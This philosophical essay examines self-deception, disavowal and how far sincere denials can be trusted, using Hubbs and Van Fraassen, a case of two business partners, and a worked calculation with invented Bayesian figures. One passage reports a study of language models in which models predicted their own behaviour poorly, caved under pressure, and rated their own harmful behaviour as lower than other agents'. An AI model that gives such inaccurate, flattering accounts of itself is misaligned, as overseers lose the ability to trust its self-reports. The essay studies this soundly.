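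The news might also correct a biased belief, since it lowers the stakes as well as making the truth bearable. The two cases should then differ in how she reaches the new answer. If her belief was biased, she has to go back over the evidence to correct it, but if she was disavowing an aim, she should be able to say what it was without reviewing any evidence.

### Avoidance, conduct and excuses

Most of these signs can come from more than one fault. Avoidance is most informative when it is selective. Hubbs (2018), in *Self-Deceptive Resistance to Self-Knowledge*, discusses Funkhouser's example of a wife who insists that her husband isn't having an affair with a friend of hers, yet avoids driving past the friend's house when he is likely to be there. If she stayed away at all hours, she might just dislike the friend. A liar may avoid a subject around other people, but she has no reason to avoid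 it when she is alone, and someone who has merely misread herself doesn't know that there is anything to avoid. Selective avoidance in private therefore suggests biased belief or disavowal. It doesn't show which, because a suspicion may be enough to make the wife avoid the house.

Conduct that tracks the denied fact is the best evidence that a denial is false. Nora moved the meeting again as soon as the first change stopped working. But she has the same aim whether she is lying, mistaken or disavowing, so her conduct is poor evidence of why she denies that aim. Her conduct counts somewhat against a plain misreading, for the reason Marcus gave about Gil, who also kept changing his methods.

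Excuses are weaker evidence. Hubbs thinks that self-deceivers typically give reasons for their beliefs when asked, and aren't lying when they do. People with well-founded beliefs do the same. It is more suspicious when someone offers a new reason as soon as an old one fails. Suppose Nora says that their main supplier is free only on Thursdays, and Victor finds out that the supplier is free all week. If the supplier's schedule had been her reason, she would probably be surprised and might offer to move the meeting back. Instead she says at once that Thursdays are quiet in the shop. Even this isn't conclusive, since people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently explained choices they had never made, though they had nothing to protect.

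### Resisting the explanation

Hubbs is mainly interested in how people react when someone explains their self-deception to them. His example comes from the 1978 song "What a Fool Believes", in which a man meets an old acquaintance and believes that she once wanted him and may want him again. Anyone else would see that she never did. Hubbs imagines a wise friend who goes through the evidence with the man and fails to persuade him. The friend then tells him that he says these things only because admitting the opposite would be too painful.

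The man could accept that his wishes shape his belief and go on believing anyway, which would be openly irrational, but he denies their influence instead. He grants that he would like her affection, but insists that he says these things because they are true. He is now wrong about himself as well as about her. Philosophers have written at length about resistance to evidence, but Hubbs thinks they have neglected this resistance to self-knowledge. He thinks it is common enough that a theory must explain it, though he doesn't claim that every self-deceiver shows it.

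He argues that the existing theories can't easily account for both the man's evasion and his sincere denial of it. Evading a particular explanation takes sophistication, as when a lawyer does it for a client, so it is hard to see how a mere bias could produce it. But if the man evades the explanation on purpose, it is hard to see how he can sincerely deny doing so.

Funkhouser and Fernández have a different problem. They say the wife avoids her friend's street because she believes her husband is having the affair. But she also avoids the fact that she has no good reason to think she believes in him. By the same reasoning, she must believe that fact too, which gives her the kind of contradictory beliefs their theory was meant to avoid. They could reply that she only suspects it, but then Mele can say the same about the affair.

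Hubbs's own explanation is that the man confuses two kinds of satisfaction. People feel satisfied when they understand something, as a reader does at the end of a detective story. They also enjoy being wanted or admired, which Hubbs calls *thumotic* satisfaction, from a Greek word for spirit. The two can feel much alike. The thought that she may come back pleases the man, and he takes the pleasure as a sign that the thought is true, so he presumes that his belief is well founded. Because he didn't reach this presumption by weighing evidence, his friend can't remove it by producing more evidence.

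This is plausible for a man who enjoys his belief. It doesn't fit Ellen so well, since she feels dread whenever biology comes up. Fingarette's theory suggests another explanation. To accept "You say this because the truth would be too painful", the man would have to admit the truth, so by refusing to admit it he avoids both the painful fact and the explanation of why he denies it. The two proposals are compatible, since the first may apply to people who are comfortable in their self-deception and the second to people who are not.

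Hubbs also supposes that if the man had similar evidence about two other people, he would immediately conclude that the woman wasn't interested. Victor could use this as a test by describing two café owners, one of whom keeps moving the meetings, and asking Nora what she makes of it. If she says that one is obviously forcing the other out, she knows how to judge such a case but isn't applying her standard to herself.

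Resistance is harder to use as evidence. Since Hubbs's man actually holds the false belief, resistance can accompany biased belief as well as disavowal. Innocent people resist too. If Nora moved the meetings for good reasons, she will reject Victor's explanation, probably heatedly. Resistance is a sign of self-deception only if the explanation is correct, and that is what Victor is trying to find out. He can at least notice whether she answers his point about the supplier or tells him that he has always been suspicious of people.

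### What a test of sincerity can find

Most checks on what people say about themselves are meant to discourage or detect lying. Courts punish perjury, researchers promise anonymity or pay for accurate answers, and interrogators look for signs of strain. These measures do little about a speaker who doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Nora could deny her aim under oath and write the same denial in a diary she never expected anyone to read.

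Van Fraassen illustrates the difficulty with a first-person story. Mme. X has told the narrator that he is deceiving himself if he thinks he still loves her. As he walks, he composes a reply in his head, explaining how constant he has been and how badly she has misjudged him. He is talking only to himself, so by every ordinary test he is completely sincere, yet he compares himself to "a cheap lawyer" who distorts the truth before a corrupt judge.

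A test of sincerity checks what a speaker is trying to get a hearer to believe. It can miss disavowal, because a speaker can refuse to accept something about herself without wanting to mislead anyone. Checks for lying may even make disavowal worse. If Nora has to testify in front of Victor's lawyer, lying becomes riskier, but acknowledging her aim also becomes more humiliating. She would be more likely to stop disavowing it in a private talk with someone who wouldn't think much worse of her. Lying is also easier in private, so the better setting depends on whether the questioner has more reason to expect lying or disavowal.

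Recent work on language models similarly separates accuracy from concealment. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, including how often they abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and then asked the models to predict their own rates. Predictions made from a description of the situation hardly correlated with behaviour (0.04). When the models saw the exact test items, the correlation rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models apparently relied on a general theory of AI systems, not special knowledge of themselves. They also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

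Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents say how many statements apply to them but not which ones. This made admissions deniable, but it didn't help where direct reports had failed. That result counts against deliberate concealment without ruling it out. The flattering error is a bias, but the study shows no motive for it, so it isn't evidence of disavowal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) likewise argues that inconsistent answers don't by themselves show that a model aimed to deceive.

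### What a denial is worth

A denial is good evidence only if the speaker would probably have said something else had the truth been different. This condition is harder to meet if disavowal is possible. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how much harder.

Let *A* mean that a business partner is trying to push the other out, and *D* that they deny it when asked. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the aim after a denial:

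P(*A* | *D*) = P(*D* | *A*) × P(*A*) / [P(*D* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*D* | not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 partners in quarrels like this one have the aim, so P(*A*) is 0.30. Of the 700 who don't have it, 665 (95%) deny it. The other 35 say they have it, perhaps out of guilt or to end the argument.

Suppose that people with the aim deny it only because they are lying or have misread themselves, and that 20% of them do so. That adds 60 false denials, for a total of 725. The probability that someone who denies the aim has it is then 60 / 725, or about 0.08, so Victor could reasonably let the matter drop.

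If some people also disavow the aim, so that 70% of those who have it deny it, then 210 of the 875 denials are false. Nora's denial lowers the probability that she has the aim only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.24. If 95% of the people with the aim denied it, her denial would leave the probability at 0.30, because people would deny the aim equally often whether or not they had it.

Conduct can make up for some of this. Suppose someone with the aim is six times as likely as someone without it to move a meeting twice to times when the other partner is busy. Suppose also that conduct is independent of denial, both among people who have the aim and among people who don't. A probability of 0.24 means odds of 0.24 to 0.76, or about 0.32. Multiplying by six gives odds of about 1.89, which is a probability of about 0.65. If only lying and misreading were possible, the same conduct would raise 0.08 to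 just 0.35. Victor should therefore use the same denial and the same diary to conclude that Nora probably has the aim if disavowal is common, and that she probably doesn't if it isn't.

The independence assumption could easily fail. Someone who lies about an aim may also take care to hide it, which makes suspicious conduct weaker evidence of the aim in a person who denies it. If the meetings were only three times as likely given the aim, the probability would be about 0.49. Victor also shouldn't multiply by six again for every Thursday he misses, because those absences all follow from one decision.

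The 70% figure depends on the aim and the speaker. It should be much lower for aims that are easy to admit. Few people would disavow wanting the desk by the window, so a sincere denial of that deserves nearly full trust. The figure should also be lower for a speaker who regularly admits unflattering things. Victor has more reason to trust Nora's word about the meetings if she freely admits that she lost the insurance papers and can't stand his nephew, and less if he has never heard her accept a fault that mattered to her.

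### A charge that no denial could answer

An accuser who knows that sincere denials can be false may stop listening to them. Van Fraassen warns that an accusation can be effective even if nobody can verify or refute it. His examples are burnings at the stake and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated Americans suspected of communism. He thinks an accuser can make a charge of self-deception "prima facie irrefutable" by exploiting an ambiguity in words like "think".

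People can think something without having it in mind. So if Nora says pushing Victor out never crossed her mind, he can reply that it didn't need to. If she says she feels only affection for him, he can reply that she doesn't know what she feels. Either reply could be true, and Marcus defends something very like the first. But if Victor can give such replies whenever he likes, nothing Nora reports about herself can count in her favour.

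Nora's denial is at most weak evidence that she has the aim, though Victor may go further and treat it as proof. With the invented figures, even if everyone with the aim denied it, a denial would raise the probability only from 0.30 to about 0.31, because nearly everyone without the aim denies it too. On that assumption, an admission would prove that Nora didn't have the aim, so Victor can't hold that her denial confirms his suspicion and that a confession would have confirmed it too. Her anger when she denied it, which he might cite, is evidence only if people who disavow an aim get angrier than people whose partners falsely accuse them, and there is no obvious reason to think so.

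The accuser can be the one deceiving himself. Van Fraassen asks readers who are quick to condemn his narrator whether somebody once betrayed them. If Nora is forcing Victor out, he doesn't have to ask whether he has neglected the shop since his father fell ill.

A confession of self-deception may be just as convenient. Van Fraassen imagines a parent who claims he deceived himself for years into thinking he didn't love his daughter, when really all his neglect and harsh words sprang from love. His confession excuses everything he did. So when people later say that they knew all along, it is worth asking what they gain by saying it.

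Nora can't settle the matter by examining herself more carefully, either. Van Fraassen points out that she would have to choose what to attend to, decide how much weight to give it and imagine other explanations, and self-deception works through these same activities. He also argues that only someone who sees the situation differently can accuse a person of self-deception. Nobody can reasonably say, "I am now deceiving myself about this, in this particular way," because recognizing the deception would end it, so Nora could say this only about her past.

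Nora's failure to agree with Victor is therefore no evidence that he is right, and he needs other grounds. Van Fraassen thinks people have some protection if their view of a situation is consistent and doesn't treat similar cases in glaringly unequal ways, because a critic then can't use their own standards against them. If Nora would happily attend a meeting that Victor had moved twice, and says the same about the café's owners, Victor loses one of his better arguments.

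Van Fraassen doesn't think any theory can end such doubts. He thinks trusting one's own understanding of oneself takes courage and need not be irrational. That may be good advice for Nora, but Victor is making a claim about somebody else, and he ought to be able to say what would change his mind. He would do best to decide this before he hears her answer, when he is less tempted to explain it away.

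He should drop the sixfold factor if an ordinary explanation accounts for the conduct equally well. Suppose he learns from the supplier's records that the only free times that autumn were the two Nora chose, whatever the supplier had told him. The probability then falls back to 0.24, which is lower than it was before he asked her.

He should lower his estimate further if she passes up an easy chance to get what she supposedly wants. Suppose a bookseller from the next town offers to buy Victor's half, and Nora talks him out of selling. If people without the aim are five times as likely to do this as people who have it, 0.65 falls to about 0.27. She might do one such thing just to appear loyal to him. But if she also moves the meeting back to a time that suits him, without his asking, and gives him her diary to read, very little of her behavior still needs the charge to explain it.

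Finally, Victor should give weight to a denial that she makes when the truth would be easy to admit. Suppose he has told her that he wants to retire, and she has gone through the dates with him and still says calmly that she wasn't trying to push him out. The figure of 70% no longer applies, because if she were disavowing the aim, he would expect her to admit it now. If only 20% of people with the aim would deny it in those circumstances, the probability that she had it is 0.35, even given her suspicious conduct, and he should withdraw the accusation.
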